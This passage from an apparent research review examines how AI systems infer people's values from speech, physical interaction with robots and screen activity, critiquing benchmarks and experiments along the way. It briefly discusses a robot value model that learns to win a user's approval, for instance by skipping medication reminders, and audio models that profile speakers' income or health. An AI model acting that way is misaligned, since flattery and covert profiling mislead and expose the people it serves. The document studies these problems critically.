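A value also has to persist beyond a single conversation. *Assessment of Personality Dimensions Across Situations Using Conversational Speech* (2025) compared impressions of the same people in a neutral interview and in a stressful conversation with a client. Their perceived personalities differed significantly between the two. The meaning of the cues changed too. Loudness was associated with perceived extraversion and agreeableness, among other traits, in the neutral interview, but with perceived neuroticism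 in the stressful conversation. A system that had recorded only the stressful conversation would have learned mostly how these people sound under pressure.

### Four seconds before an answer about religion

Yun and colleagues suggested that a voice assistant might infer something from a long pause before an answer that touches on religion. Suppose Ana's assistant asks, "Shall I keep Sunday morning free for the service?" and Ana pauses for four seconds before saying, "Yes, all right."

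| Possible explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Her faith matters a great deal to her | She brings it up unprompted on other days and gives up other things for it |
| She no longer believes, and her mother is in the room | She answers differently when she is alone |
| She is trying to remember whether she is free | She pauses as long before questions about the dentist |
| The service is a memorial and she is grieving | The pauses stop after a few months |
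| She is speaking her second language, or she stammers | She pauses on every subject |
| The network delayed the sound | The device's log records the delay |

Only the first explanation involves a strongly held religious value. The second could involve a different value, such as not upsetting her family. Most of the checks need only her usual pauses for comparison, but an assistant that has just started talking with her doesn't have these, so it shouldn't draw a conclusion.

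An example with invented numbers shows how little the pause adds. Suppose religion matters greatly to 200 out of 800 users, and 20% of them pause this long before the question, as do 15% of the other 600. Then 40 religious users and 90 others pause, so someone who pauses has a 31% chance of being religious (40 out of 130), compared with 25% before the assistant heard anything. To be useful, the pause would have to be several times more common among religious people than among everyone else.

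The right answer for a pause like this is "no evidence". *Value Faces* (2026) used a language model to rate people's values from written conversations, with a "No data" option for any value that a conversation didn't touch on. In pilot tests without this option, models gave artificially low ratings to values that nobody had discussed. Gemini made this mistake about P6 and national security. A voice system without such an option could also make the opposite mistake of reading too much into a sound, because there is always some sound to interpret.

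In this case the assistant doesn't need Ana's religious values. It can ask whether she wants the reminder every week.

### What audio models infer about speakers

Researchers have tested inferences about who the speaker is more than any other kind. In *HearSay Benchmark*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave 13 audio models 22,064 real recordings, mostly from public lectures, and asked about eight attributes of the speakers. They checked the answers against biographies and public records. Nine of the models were open-source and four were closed, including GPT-4o-Audio and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All figures below are percentages, and a refusal counts as a wrong answer.

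| Attribute | Correct, open models | Correct, closed models | Best single model | Refused, open | Refused, closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 93 | 66 | 96 | 1 | 17 |
| Health | 43 | 40 | 50 | 10 | 11 |
| Age | 31 | 20 | 50 | 1 | 9 |
| Social stratum | 27 | 25 | 47 | 5 | 18 |
| Accent | 26 | 28 | 54 | 0 | 18 |
| Income | 26 | 17 | 61 | 20 | 51 |
| Weight | 25 | 16 | 44 | 11 | 36 |
| Education | 15 | 11 | 58 | 5 | 29 |

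Average accuracy was low for every attribute except gender, but some models did much better than others. Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni-Flash was right about income 61% of the time and education 58% of the time. GPT-4o-Audio refused every question about weight and 94% of those about income, but only 20% of those about health. When the researchers told six models not to infer personal attributes, the average refusal rate rose from 28% to nearly 100% for income but stayed below 1% for gender.

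The researchers used two controls to find out where the answers came from. In the first, models received only a transcript. The best score was far below the score with audio, and also below chance. This suggests the answers came from the voice, but a model with no information should score at chance. Refusals and unusable answers might explain the low scores, in which case the control doesn't fully show that the words were uninformative.

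The second control was an empty recording, which showed what each model guessed by default. Qwen3-Omni-Flash moved away from its default guesses when given a real voice, while MERaLION, a weaker model, hardly did. Yet MERaLION had the second-highest score on income, at 52%, so a model can apparently do well on this test by repeating a common answer. A model could likewise score well at inferring values by always guessing the typical value profile.

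HearSay didn't ask about values, but a model that can detect age or social class can guess them from a stereotype.

*The Man Behind the Sound* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) did include personality among the twelve attributes it tested. The best system, which used Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 74.7 out of 100 on personality, its lowest score, and 100 on gender. On recordings of just three people, it scored 75 on personality and human listeners scored 44. For a pilot study, the team could find no audio data with personality labels, so they used emotion instead, reasoning that emotion strongly reflects personality. The pilot therefore treated mood as a lasting trait, the same mistake that led Gemini to misjudge P10.

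A home assistant also has to identify who is talking, or it may add the father's worries about safety to Ana's profile. *PALM-Bench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested this with recordings of 27 people, 16 speaking Chinese and 11 English. Models had to recognise a named person, summarise what that person said, and use a profile of the person to answer questions such as which book to recommend. Without a description of the voices, most of the five open models recognised almost nobody. A written description helped, but the models still struggled when several people spoke. Qwen3-Omni's summaries of one person's speech scored 52.9 when that person was alone and 19.6 when there were four speakers.

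The profiles in PALM-Bench contain traits such as "outgoing" and interests such as favourite authors. A language model wrote the profiles from transcripts and people then checked them, so they are not the speakers' descriptions of themselves. A model could therefore get a perfect score on the benchmark by using a profile that the speaker would reject.

The AURAL team took a more cautious approach. Their written reasoning describes how a voice sounds and leaves out inferences about stable personality, illness and social status. It may mention apparent age, gender or accent only when that affects the reply, as when a child's voice calls for simpler words. The team's reason is that inferring emotion from a voice "can shade into profiling". The same reason applies to values, which aren't on the team's list of exclusions but are as stable as personality and no easier to hear.

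Leaving these inferences out of the training data doesn't remove a model's ability to make them. The team trained versions of Qwen2.5-Omni and Kimi-Audio, two models that had already answered questions about speakers' social class in HearSay and hardly ever refused. The AURAL evaluations covered emotion, empathetic replies and general reasoning, so they can't show whether the new versions would refuse such questions. The team also acknowledges that Gemini's reasoning may contain biased impressions of age, gender or accent.

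### Listeners who agree and are wrong

Research on personality gives the best indication of how well people might hear values in a voice. *How Do You Say 'Hello'?* found that listeners agreed strongly about strangers' personalities after hearing only that word, and *Forming social impressions from voices in native and foreign languages* found the same for most traits with "Hola". Listeners also form stable impressions of a speaker's values and beliefs, according to *Do voices carry valid information about a speaker's personality*.

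Listeners can agree about a speaker and still be wrong. *Shared Schemas, Not Accurate Signals* compared 400 listeners' impressions of 100 speakers with descriptions from the speakers themselves and from people who knew them. Its subtitle calls first impressions from voices "consistent but inaccurate". This is a serious problem for checking a model against human annotators, because a model that has learned the annotators' stereotypes will pass the check.

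Studies that use the speakers' own questionnaires find weaker results. *Automatically classifying self-rated personality scores from speech*, from 2016, used both words and sound to predict five personality traits, with accuracy 6.4% to 19.2% better than chance. Extroversion was harder to predict than neuroticism or openness, though one might expect it to be the easiest to hear. Lukac (2024), in *Speech-based personality prediction using deep learning with acoustic and linguistic embeddings*, studied a much larger group of 2,045 people and sensibly concludes that voice-based assessment could complement other research tools.

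Inferring personality from voice, and then values from personality, would lose more information. Suppose a model's estimate of a trait correlates at .30 with the speaker's own score, and the trait correlates at .30 with a value. If the voice reveals the value only through that trait, the estimate will correlate with the value at about .09 (.30 × .30), which is too weak to be useful for advising one person.

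As of October 2026, no published study appears to have inferred Schwartz's values, or a comparable set, from speech and checked the results against the speakers' own answers. The closest precedent for inferring values is *Predicting Demographics, Moral Foundations, and Human Values from Digital Behaviors* (2017), which used the Schwartz questionnaire as its baseline but relied on people's digital activity rather than their speech.

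### Accent, language, disability and culture

A method that works on average can still fail for particular groups, and voices differ between groups in ways unrelated to values.

Accents can cause systems to mishear words. In one of Billa's examples, the recogniser turned "mountie" into "Amante", and both the pipeline and the speech model then placed a Canadian policeman in New York. A similar error in a conversation about values could do more damage. If a system misses the "don't" in "I don't go to church", it hears the opposite of what the speaker said. Speakers whose accents it often mishears will be affected most.

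A system can also recognise an accent correctly but draw an unjustified conclusion from it. For example, it might detect a Korean accent and raise its estimate of how much the speaker values tradition. Average questionnaire scores can't be compared between countries, so they don't support that adjustment.

The evidence covers few languages. HearSay is mostly in English, and AURAL and PALM-Bench are in Chinese and English. Many people also speak to assistants in a second language, where they hesitate more and use simpler sentences. Someone with firm views on a matter may sound unsure because she is searching for a word.

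Illness and disability affect the same cues. Parkinson's disease can flatten a voice, a stammer creates pauses, and a person with hearing loss may speak loudly when calm. If Ana's father has had a stroke, his slow reply about living alone may reflect the effort of speaking. The system probably won't detect the stroke, since even the best model in HearSay was right about health only half the time. If it did, it would hold medical information he may never have meant to share.

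Cultures differ in how long polite people wait before answering and in how much feeling they let others hear. Comparing a person's speech with how they normally speak corrects for some of this difference. It would show that Ana's four-second pause is unusual for her, but not why she paused. It also wouldn't correct for a cultural habit of pausing specifically before talking about religion.

### The study that would fill the gap

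A useful study could follow the method of *AI and My Values* but add audio, many more participants, and two rounds of the questionnaire in each person's own language. Participants would talk with an assistant about decisions they had made and why, on several occasions, some calm and some stressful. They would also read the same short, neutral passage aloud. Because everyone would read the same words, any information about their values in these recordings would have to come from the voice.

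One model would then estimate each person's values in a matched-input comparison, and would be allowed to answer "no data". Researchers would test it on people whose recordings were not used to train it, and report the results for each value and each group.

The model should predict values better than both the typical profile and a guess based only on age, gender, education and country. The second comparison is more revealing. If recordings of the fixed passage predict values no better than those four facts do, the model is probably inferring the speaker's demographic group from the voice and guessing their values from that.

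Comparing groups requires a large sample. Suppose the model's guesses correlate at .30 with the questionnaire for native speakers and at .15 for people with a foreign accent. Researchers would need about 630 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. A study with twenty participants, like the text study, would almost certainly miss it.

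A negative result would also be useful. If values can be inferred as well from transcripts as from audio, a company has no reason to keep the recordings for that purpose.

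## Inferring values from physical behaviour

A robot bringing a man tea starts to carry the cup over his open laptop, and he pushes its arm so that the cup goes around instead. He does this without speaking, so a voice assistant would have learned nothing from it.

Many robots wouldn't learn anything either. In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) explain that conventional control software treats a push as a disturbance. The arm gives way safely, but when the person lets go, it returns to its original behaviour, in this case passing over the laptop. They argue that people often push a robot because it is doing the task wrong, so the robot should treat the push as evidence of what they want. They found that learning from pushes improved task performance and user satisfaction.

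Such a robot learns a reward function, a rule that scores every way of doing a task, and then acts in whichever way scores highest. A reward function for serving tea might subtract one point for every second the trip takes and ten for every second the cup spends over electronics. The one and the ten are weights, usually written θ (theta), and they express how much each thing matters in the task. Robotics papers often call these weights the person's "values". This sense of the word is much narrower than Schwartz's, which refers to guiding principles in a person's life rather than preferences about a single task.

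### Pushes, commands and jigsaws

People also show robots what they want by demonstrating a task, giving orders and leaving a room in a particular state. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) treats all of these as choices. For each kind of behaviour, the robot has to know which options the person had and translate each option into movements, because the reward function scores only movements.

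| What the robot observes | Movements it stands for | Options it competes with |
|---|---|---|
| A demonstration: he guides the arm along a whole path | That path | Other paths |
| A correction: he pushes the arm partway through | The robot's planned path, bent by the push | Other pushes |
| A command: "Keep away from the laptop" | Any path that fits the words | Other things he could have said |
| The state of the room when the robot arrives | Any past behaviour that would have left the room like this | Other states the room could have been in |

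The last row is the least obvious. When a half-finished jigsaw covers the dining table, the robot's conclusion depends on where it assumes the family would otherwise have eaten. If they usually eat at that table, they have presumably been eating elsewhere to spare the jigsaw, and the robot should leave it alone even though nobody has told it to. But the table would look the same if they always ate in the kitchen and had given up nothing to spare the jigsaw.

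A robot can use several kinds of evidence together. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) describes a person teaching a robot arm to assemble a chair by guiding it, nudging it and ranking its attempts. All three kinds of input train one reward model. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) adds another kind, the changes people make to the surroundings.

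A robot can easily misread a person's physical corrections if it interprets each one separately. In *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021), a robot is carrying a bag of groceries between two arms, and one arm is heading for an obstacle. The person pushes that arm away from the obstacle, which moves it closer to the other arm. They intend to adjust the other arm next, but a robot that learns from each push on its own infers that they want the bag squeezed. The paper proposes interpreting the pushes as a sequence, because a person may briefly accept a badly held bag to deal with something more urgent.

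### What one push shows

Even an isolated push is ambiguous, because people don't always choose what suits them best. The usual model of this is the noisy-choice rule:

P(choice | θ) ∝ exp(β × reward)

The left side is the probability that someone with weights θ makes a particular choice. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the robot computes the right side for every available option and divides each result by the total to make the probabilities add up to 1. When the rationality coefficient β is 0, people choose at random, and as β grows they pick the best option more reliably.

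Bayes' rule then turns the probability of a choice into a belief about the person:

P(θ | choice) ∝ P(choice | θ) × P(θ)

Here P(θ) is the belief before the choice. Suppose the robot considers two explanations of the push, starts with even odds between them, and uses these rewards:

| | Cup goes around | Cup goes over |
|---|---|---|
| He wants to protect the laptop | −1 | −3 |
| He wants his tea quickly | −2 | −1 |

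With β = 1, exp(−1) is .368 and exp(−3) is .050. Someone protecting the laptop therefore sends the cup around it with probability .368 ÷ (.368 + .050), or .88. The same calculation for someone in a hurry gives .27. The belief that he wants to protect the laptop rises from .50 to .88 ÷ (.88 + .27), or about .77. With β = 3, the two probabilities are .998 and .047, and the belief rises to about .95.

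Now suppose a low shelf had kept him from pushing the arm over the laptop. He would then have pushed it around the laptop with probability 1, whatever he wanted. The robot therefore learns nothing about him from the same push, and its belief stays at .50.

Behaviour reveals a person's values only relative to the options he had. The golfer whose robot watches him leave every Saturday may seem to rank golf above his family, but if his children spend Saturdays with their grandmother, staying at home with them was never an option. Cameras rarely record the options people turned down. It also matters which options a person believes he has. If Ana's father doesn't know that he can push the arm, he may leave it alone without approving of the route.

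The formula also shows that a choice reveals little about strength of feeling. It uses only the product of β and the reward, so β = 3 with rewards of −1 and −3 gives the same probabilities as β = 1 with rewards of −3 and −9. As with the unused gym membership, the choice alone can't distinguish a careful person with a mild concern for his laptop from a careless person with a strong one. The difference between .77 and .95 came from a number the researcher chose.

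The list of explanations matters just as much. Perhaps he pushed the arm because it was blocking the television. That explanation isn't on the robot's list, so the robot raises the probability of the wrong explanation, the laptop, to .77 after one push and .91 after a second identical push. Adding a third explanation, "some other reason", under which both paths are equally likely, makes the robot more cautious. If all three explanations start at one in three, one push with β = 1 raises the probability of the laptop explanation to only .53 and leaves .30 for the unknown reason.

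Mao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind*, doubt that methods of this kind can fully recover what people have in mind, because people act with limited information, cognitive ability and time, and current models don't account for these limits properly. Neural networks can learn the effects of these limits directly from behaviour, but they need a lot of data. The review cites a criticism that one such network, ToMnet, needed 32 million samples to infer goals about as well as a six-month-old. An infant learning that way would need 175,000 labelled demonstrations a day, whereas a man drinking tea in his flat provides perhaps five.

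### People who know the robot is learning

Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that a person does the task as she would if no robot were learning from her. But people behave differently when they are teaching. Ana, carrying a cup on her own, might pass within a hand's width of a laptop. When she shows the robot how to do it, she swings the cup out in a wide arc to emphasise that it should stay clear of the laptop. If the robot treats this demonstration as her normal behaviour, it will learn that she wants half a metre of clearance and will keep taking needlessly wide detours when it carries her tea.

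Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2016, builds teaching into the model by describing the task as a game in which a human and a robot share a reward function that only the human knows. The robot has to learn this function to help, and the human has a reason to be informative because a robot that understands her is more useful.

In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) worked out how a person and a robot should behave in a small cooking game. The person wants soup, but the robot starts out believing that she wants salad. Of the two dishes, only salad needs spinach. On her second turn, she waits. A robot that interprets her actions literally learns little from this and never works out what she is making. A robot that expects her to be helpful reasons that she would have added the spinach if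 she had wanted salad, so it switches to soup.

They also computed how often each approach would produce the right meal from four possible recipes:

| How reliably the person chooses well | Ordinary method | Cooperative method |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly | 71% | 100% |

The advantage is large except when the person acts almost at random. However, these results come from calculations, not from experiments with people cooking. The calculations assume that people follow the same noisy-choice rule that the robot uses to interpret them, and real people may not follow it.

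In this game the robot learns from something the person didn't do, as Gemini did from P6's silence on national security in the 2026 chat study. The inference is sound in the kitchen because the cook knows that the robot is waiting for a signal and that spinach would be the obvious one. P6, however, didn't know that anyone was waiting for his views on defence. A robot that assumes all behaviour is meant to teach it will see intended signals in what people do when they have forgotten it is there.

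Even when a person is trying to teach a robot what they want, the two need a shared convention for what the person's actions mean. Fisac and colleagues give the example of a person with a red and a blue button and a robot that can fetch a red or a blue object. Pressing blue to request the red object works if both expect it. Most people would match the colours without thinking, but that convention has no mathematical advantage.

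The cooking game also assumes that the person can tell what the robot currently believes. *Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) instead models a person who estimates the robot's beliefs from its actions. This method aligned the robot with its simulated partner better than three alternatives did. When the simulated person chose nearly at random (β = 0.5), the robot never settled on an answer. Surprisingly, a nearly perfect chooser (β = 10) taught the robot less well than a moderately reliable one (β = 5), although person and robot agreed sooner on what the robot believed. The paper suggests that highly rational people produce fewer instructive actions, which would be worth checking with real people.

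### The scout game

*In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022) tested two-way teaching on people. Each player commanded three robot scouts crossing an unknown map of 20 by 20 squares. On the way, the scouts could save time, investigate suspicious devices, explore more of the map or collect gold bricks. The researchers gave each player percentages for the importance of these four goals but hid these percentages from the scouts, which started by weighting every goal at 25%.

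In each round, every scout proposed a route and the player accepted or rejected each one, so there were eight possible replies. When the player accepted a route, the scouts raised the weights of the goals it served. They also learned by working out how each of the eight replies would have changed their estimate, assuming that a helpful player picks the reply that brings the estimate closest to the truth.

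The robot scouts always proposed the routes that looked best on their current estimate, even if another proposal would have taught them more. This was deliberate, because the most informative questions tend to be ones the robot is very unsure about, and asking them can make it look incompetent. By contrast, a player who sees three sensible routes that all ignore the suspicious devices knows at once what the scouts have misunderstood.

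The analysis covered 135 students, divided equally among three versions of the game.

| | Proposals only | Brief explanation | Full explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What players saw | The route | The route and its main benefit | The benefit, the cost and how the scouts' weights had changed |
| Match between the scouts' weights and the player's (τ) | .2 | .4 | .5 |
| Players' judgement of the scouts' weights | No improvement | Improved | Improved, and most accurate |
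| Average playing time | 21 minutes | 23 minutes | 32 minutes |

Kendall's τ (tau) measures how well two rankings agree, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. If no two goals are equally important, a τ of .2 means that the scouts put 60% of the pairs of goals in the right order, and .5 means 75%. Guessing would give 50%. The scouts that explained nothing therefore learned rather little in about fifteen rounds. One sentence of explanation per route helped considerably, even though all the scouts used the same learning method. Players gave better feedback when they could see what the scouts were trying to do.

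The full explanation took players about ten minutes longer than the brief one and helped them understand the scouts, but the scouts didn't learn significantly more from it. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the game may have left players too little attention to use the extra detail, or that eight possible replies were too few to convey what they had understood. Trust was no higher in any group, possibly because the scouts always reached their destination in the end.

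The researchers removed thirteen players from these results as outliers, seven of them from the full-explanation group. A larger limitation is that the researchers assigned the values, so a player told to put gold first may not care about gold at all. The game shows that people can convey priorities to a machine by saying yes and no, provided they can see its reasons, but it can't show whether a machine would discover priorities that people already have. The experiment also used no physical robots, because the pandemic had moved it to a web browser.

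### Robots that adopt a teammate's priorities

*Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2023) reports two experiments in which University of Michigan students played a different game. Each participant led a soldier through 40 buildings, some of which hid gunmen. A drone reported the chance of danger, and a software adviser recommended whether to send in an armoured robot first. Sending the robot took about 15 seconds, but a soldier who met a gunman without it lost five points of health. Good advice therefore depended on how much the participant personally cared about health compared with time.

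Each participant played three missions with three versions of the adviser. The first assumed that the participant shared its priorities. The second learned the participant's priorities and used them to predict what she would do, but still based its recommendations on its own priorities. The third learned her priorities and adopted them.

| | Assumed | Learned only | Learned and adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
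| Average trust, adviser started from typical priorities (30 students) | .73 | .71 | .72 |
| Average trust, adviser started with no information (24 students) | .42 | .45 | .65 |
| Choices matching the advice, out of 40 (same 24 students) | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
| Team performance (same 24 students) | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

When the adviser started from the typical priorities of earlier players, which leaned towards protecting the soldier, adapting to the individual had no measurable benefit. Participants said they would be less willing to rely on the adapting version than on the one that didn't adapt, perhaps because the adapting version was less predictable. When the adviser started with no information, adapting raised trust and lowered the reported workload. The differences in team performance were not statistically significant.

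Comparing the two experiments is risky because different students took part, but an adviser that started from typical priorities and learned nothing about the individual earned more trust (.73) than one that started from nothing and adapted (.65). Systems that infer values from speech would similarly need to outperform the typical value profile.

The rise in trust may also come mostly from agreement. Participants usually had enough information to decide for themselves, and they trusted the adviser that recommended what they already planned to do. They felt they performed better with it, although the scores don't establish that they did. This is perceived alignment, which flattery could also produce. Before each mission, participants set a slider to show how much they cared about health and time. Comparing the adviser's estimate with the slider would have tested its inference directly, but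 the reported results don't include that comparison.

A companion chapter, *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2024), found, using simulated people, that mismatched priorities reduced trust mainly when danger was common. Trust could also be low when priorities matched. In towns where danger was rare, very cautious simulated people distrusted an equally cautious adviser, because they judged it by outcomes and most of its precautions proved unnecessary. The chapter also includes a study of 24 students, but its figures are identical to those in the second experiment, so it isn't independent confirmation.

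### Where the cups go

People might care about a soldier's health in situations other than a computer game, but most of what a home robot learns is more mundane. In *In-situ Value-aligned Human-Robot Interactions with Physical Constraints*, Li, Jiao and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of everyday household activities for robots equipped with language models. They argue that finishing a task isn't enough, and that a robot should also learn people's preferences and apply them in future situations while respecting physical limits. Those limits matter for inference as well as safety. If the robot puts the cups on the low shelf because its arm can't reach the high one, and Ana's father leaves them there, that doesn't show he prefers low shelves.

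Suppose he does prefer the low shelf and moves the cups there himself. A language model can generalise from very little, so it might guess that he wants everything he uses daily within reach, and then that he values independence. The robot can check the first guess, which is about a broader preference, by watching where he puts the plates. But the second guess is about what matters in his life, and the only evidence for it is where he keeps his dishes.

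He may want to get his own cup without help. He may also be afraid of falling off a stool, which would suggest security, or his late wife may always have kept the cups there, which would suggest tradition. Or his shoulder might hurt. One reward function, with a high weight on low shelves, fits all four explanations perfectly. Watching him put cups away on more mornings will make the weight more precise but won't help to choose among the explanations.

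New situations can help if the explanations predict different behaviour in them. A man who wants to manage alone will probably refuse when the robot offers to fetch a cup, whereas a man who is afraid of falling will probably accept. If his shoulder is the reason, he may move the cups back up when it heals. The robot would need to see his choices in several such situations and have a record of his options in each.

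A robot can be certain of a person's preference and still learn little about his values. In the laptop example, most people would avoid pouring tea into the computer, whether or not they give security a high priority. To use invented numbers, 80% of people who give security a high priority might protect the laptop, and so might 70% of everyone else. If the robot became certain that he wanted to protect it, its belief that security is a high priority for him would rise only from .50 to .53, which is .8 ÷ (.8 + .7).

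A learned reward can help identify a person's values, but only after it has passed tests that robot studies seldom set. Weights learned in the kitchen should predict the person's choices in unrelated settings, and should still do so months later. Prediction alone isn't quite enough, because a bad shoulder also predicts behaviour in many settings, including which shoes someone buys. Researchers therefore also need to ask people for their reasons and compare the inferred value with an independent baseline. Neither the scout game nor the Michigan experiments compared what the machine had learned with a questionnaire on values.

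*Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a literature review, found only two studies in which people explored or interacted with a system to assess its alignment. In one of them, Sanneman and Shah found that alignment between people's goals and a robot's reward function has two separate components, which they called feature alignment and policy alignment. The names suggest that checking both would be useful, because a robot can behave as its owner wishes (the policy) while tracking different things from the ones the owner cares about (the features), and nobody will notice until the situation changes.

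A robot that has learned that the cups belong on the low shelf can put them away without knowing why they go there. It needs an estimate of the person's values when it reaches a situation for which it has learned no preference, such as when Ana's father gets out the stepladder to change a light bulb. If the robot has inferred that he prizes independence, it might leave him to it. If it has inferred that he is anxious about safety, it might offer to change the bulb itself or ring Ana. Getting his values wrong is more serious than putting a cup in the wrong place, because the mistake affects every new decision the robot makes for him. Such mistakes are harder to find in a vision-language-action model, because it can work without an explicit list of value weights to inspect.

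### More than one value at a time

Most reward functions produce a single number, so a robot can always offset a small loss of independence with a large enough gain in safety. In *Dynamic Value Spaces*, Soucar and Steen (2026) object that training a robot towards one objective assumes a single underlying value, whereas people hold several values that often conflict. They propose giving embodied AI what they call a moral compass.

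The compass starts with a list of basic values. A set of priorities gives each value a non-negative weight, and the weights add up to 1. The compass is a probability distribution over all such sets, and it changes over time. The distribution matters because the same set of weights can describe people with different needs. If a robot gives safety and independence .5 each, that could describe a man who always wants a compromise, or one who wants to be left alone on good days and looked after on bad ones, and so would not be suited by a compromise on either. A distribution can distinguish these two cases. However, Soucar and Steen also want it to follow moods and other short-term influences, so it would partly record passing states rather than lasting values.

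The robot chooses an action based on how well it would do the job, how well the values behind it match the compass, and how much the robot would learn from the person's response. The person gives a thumbs up or down, and the compass shifts towards the values behind the actions that people liked. The formula on the slides seems to need correcting first. It maximises a measure that normally grows as two distributions move apart, so it would favour the actions that match the compass least.

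The proposal dates from February 2026 and reports no user study. One difficulty is that the compass belongs to the robot and changes with the user's approval. The slides give language models' tendency to agree with users as an example of misalignment, but a robot that learns from thumbs up is rewarded for the same tendency. If Ana's father approves whenever the robot fails to remind him about his tablets, the compass will move towards whichever value the robot associates with not reminding him.

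Soucar and Steen also expect researchers to read the compass and spot misalignment early. This requires each label to refer to the value it appears to name. The robot learns which values an action expresses from the same thumbs that set the compass, so it could predict the father's responses equally well if the words "safety" and "independence" were swapped throughout. Only outside evidence, such as his own account of what is important to him, can establish which value each label refers to.

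## Inferring values from screens, cameras and combined data

Ana spends much of her day on a laptop, where a kitchen robot wouldn't see what she does. She pays bills, writes to her brother and looks at flats in other cities. Screenshots capture all of this, often along with the reasons she gives other people, so they are richer evidence of her values than a push on a robot's arm. But a screen also shows other people's words, and a system that adds a camera or a wristband has to determine how much weight to give each new source.

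### From screenshots to statements about a person

Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues (2025), in *Creating General User Models from Computer Use*, built the General User Model (GUM), a collection of plain-English statements about one person, each with a confidence from 0 to 1.

When the person types or clicks, a program takes a screenshot, and a vision-language model (Qwen 2.5 VL) describes it in writing. After a privacy filter, a second model (Llama 3.3) writes a statement about the person, inferred from the description, and rates its confidence from 1 to 10. The program rescales this rating. A search then finds older statements on the same subject, and Llama revises them in light of the new one.

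In one example, screenshots showed the user switching between a paper he was writing and an ice cream video. GUM generated the statement that he "periodically views ice cream recipes while writing", with a confidence of 6 out of 10. Later he sent recipes to a colleague during a meeting, and GUM generated another statement with a confidence of 6. It merged the two into "regularly distracted by ice cream recipes" and raised the confidence to 10.

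Each statement also gets a score for how quickly it goes out of date, because "is eating ice cream" expires sooner than "is a PhD student". The paper's text gives lasting facts a high score, but its search formula, as printed, would cut the relevance of such a fact by about 86% in a day. A system for tracking values would need to keep lasting facts relevant for longer, since values should be among the longest-lasting things it records.

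### Accuracy and calibration

A system is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the statements to which it assigns a confidence of 0.8 should be true. The Brier score measures both calibration and how well the system separates true statements from false ones. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a true statement counts as 1 and a false one as 0, so a lower score is better.

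Suppose a system gives ten statements a confidence of .8. If eight are true, the score is (8 × .04 + 2 × .64) ÷ 10, or .16. If only five are true, the score is .34.

Shaikh and colleagues tested GUM on emails and then on screenshots, asking people to judge statements about themselves.

| | Emails | Screenshots |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 18 | 5 |
| Material | 200 recent emails each | Five days of computer use |
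| Statements judged accurate | 76% | 79% |
| GUM's Brier score | .17 | .28 |
| Score for giving every statement the average accuracy | .18 | .17 |
| Score for always answering .5 | .25 | .25 |

The paper calls both results calibrated. That is reasonable for the emails, where every sampled statement with full confidence was accurate, but the score for the screenshots is worse than giving every statement a confidence of .5. According to the paper, most of the error came from giving true statements too little confidence. Underconfidence is safer than overconfidence for an assistant that might interrupt people, but it makes the confidence levels less useful for deciding which statements to trust.

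Without the search for older statements, accuracy on the emails hardly changed (73%), but the Brier score worsened to .36.

These accuracy figures are weak evidence about inferring values, because many of the statements were plain facts, such as where someone works. In one of the few that went further, GUM concluded from emails about food deliveries that a participant valued convenience and would pay for it. This resembles Gemini's use of a cheap kebab as evidence about wealth, although this participant didn't call the conclusion wrong, only "weird seeing this in writing". The participants in the screenshot study were also acquaintances of the researchers, or acquaintances of those acquaintances, because few others would have trusted the researchers enough to install the program.

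### Motives, goals and good moments to help

Two systems from 2026 try to infer why people do what they do. *Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to look for connections between a person's activities within each day, then between the conclusions from different days. Nine people rated its statements and GUM's on a scale from −3 to +3. Its statements scored much higher for revealing who the person was and not just what they did (1.17 against −0.37). They scored somewhat lower for accuracy (1.30 against 1.72), but that difference could be due to chance.

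Some of the errors were about what should matter to the user. In a separate test with 12 people, the system inferred that one participant's cooking with friends competed with his research, and classed this as a problem. He agreed that the two competed but didn't think this was bad. A system that assumes work should come first overrides the user's own priorities.

*What Are You Really Trying to Do?* (Sapkota, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) introduces Tempo, which uses Gemini 3 Flash to group clicks into actions, actions into activities, and activities into long-term goals. Someone who compares rents and looks up schools in another city may be trying to build a stable home for a growing family, or to leave a place where she no longer belongs. The paper argues that more data or better models can't always determine which, so Tempo lets people rewrite its conclusions.

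Fourteen people used it for a week and rated 80% of the full system's goals as at least somewhat accurate. They were less positive about whether the whole set of goals reflected what mattered to them and not just what they happened to do, with an average rating of .57 on a scale from −3 to +3. The average was .79 for a version without the participants' descriptions of themselves, and .07 for one that also skipped the grouping into actions and activities.

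Other assistants mainly learn when help is welcome. *Deep Personalization* (Shao, Bian and colleagues, 2026) presents Coco, a desktop assistant that watches the screen and repeatedly decides whether to offer help. It learns from whether people accept or dismiss its offers, and from signs that they needed help when it was silent. In a week-long study with ten people, its F1 score rose from .199 to .515, out of a maximum of 1. F1 combines the share of offers that people welcomed with the share of wanted help that Coco offered. The researchers could count a missed opportunity only when someone asked for help, so the real scores may be lower.

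Coco learned one researcher's preference about interruptions, which was to be offered help when filling in a "TODO" but not when only scrolling past it. Coco also stores GUM-style statements about the user, but the user study didn't test whether they were true.

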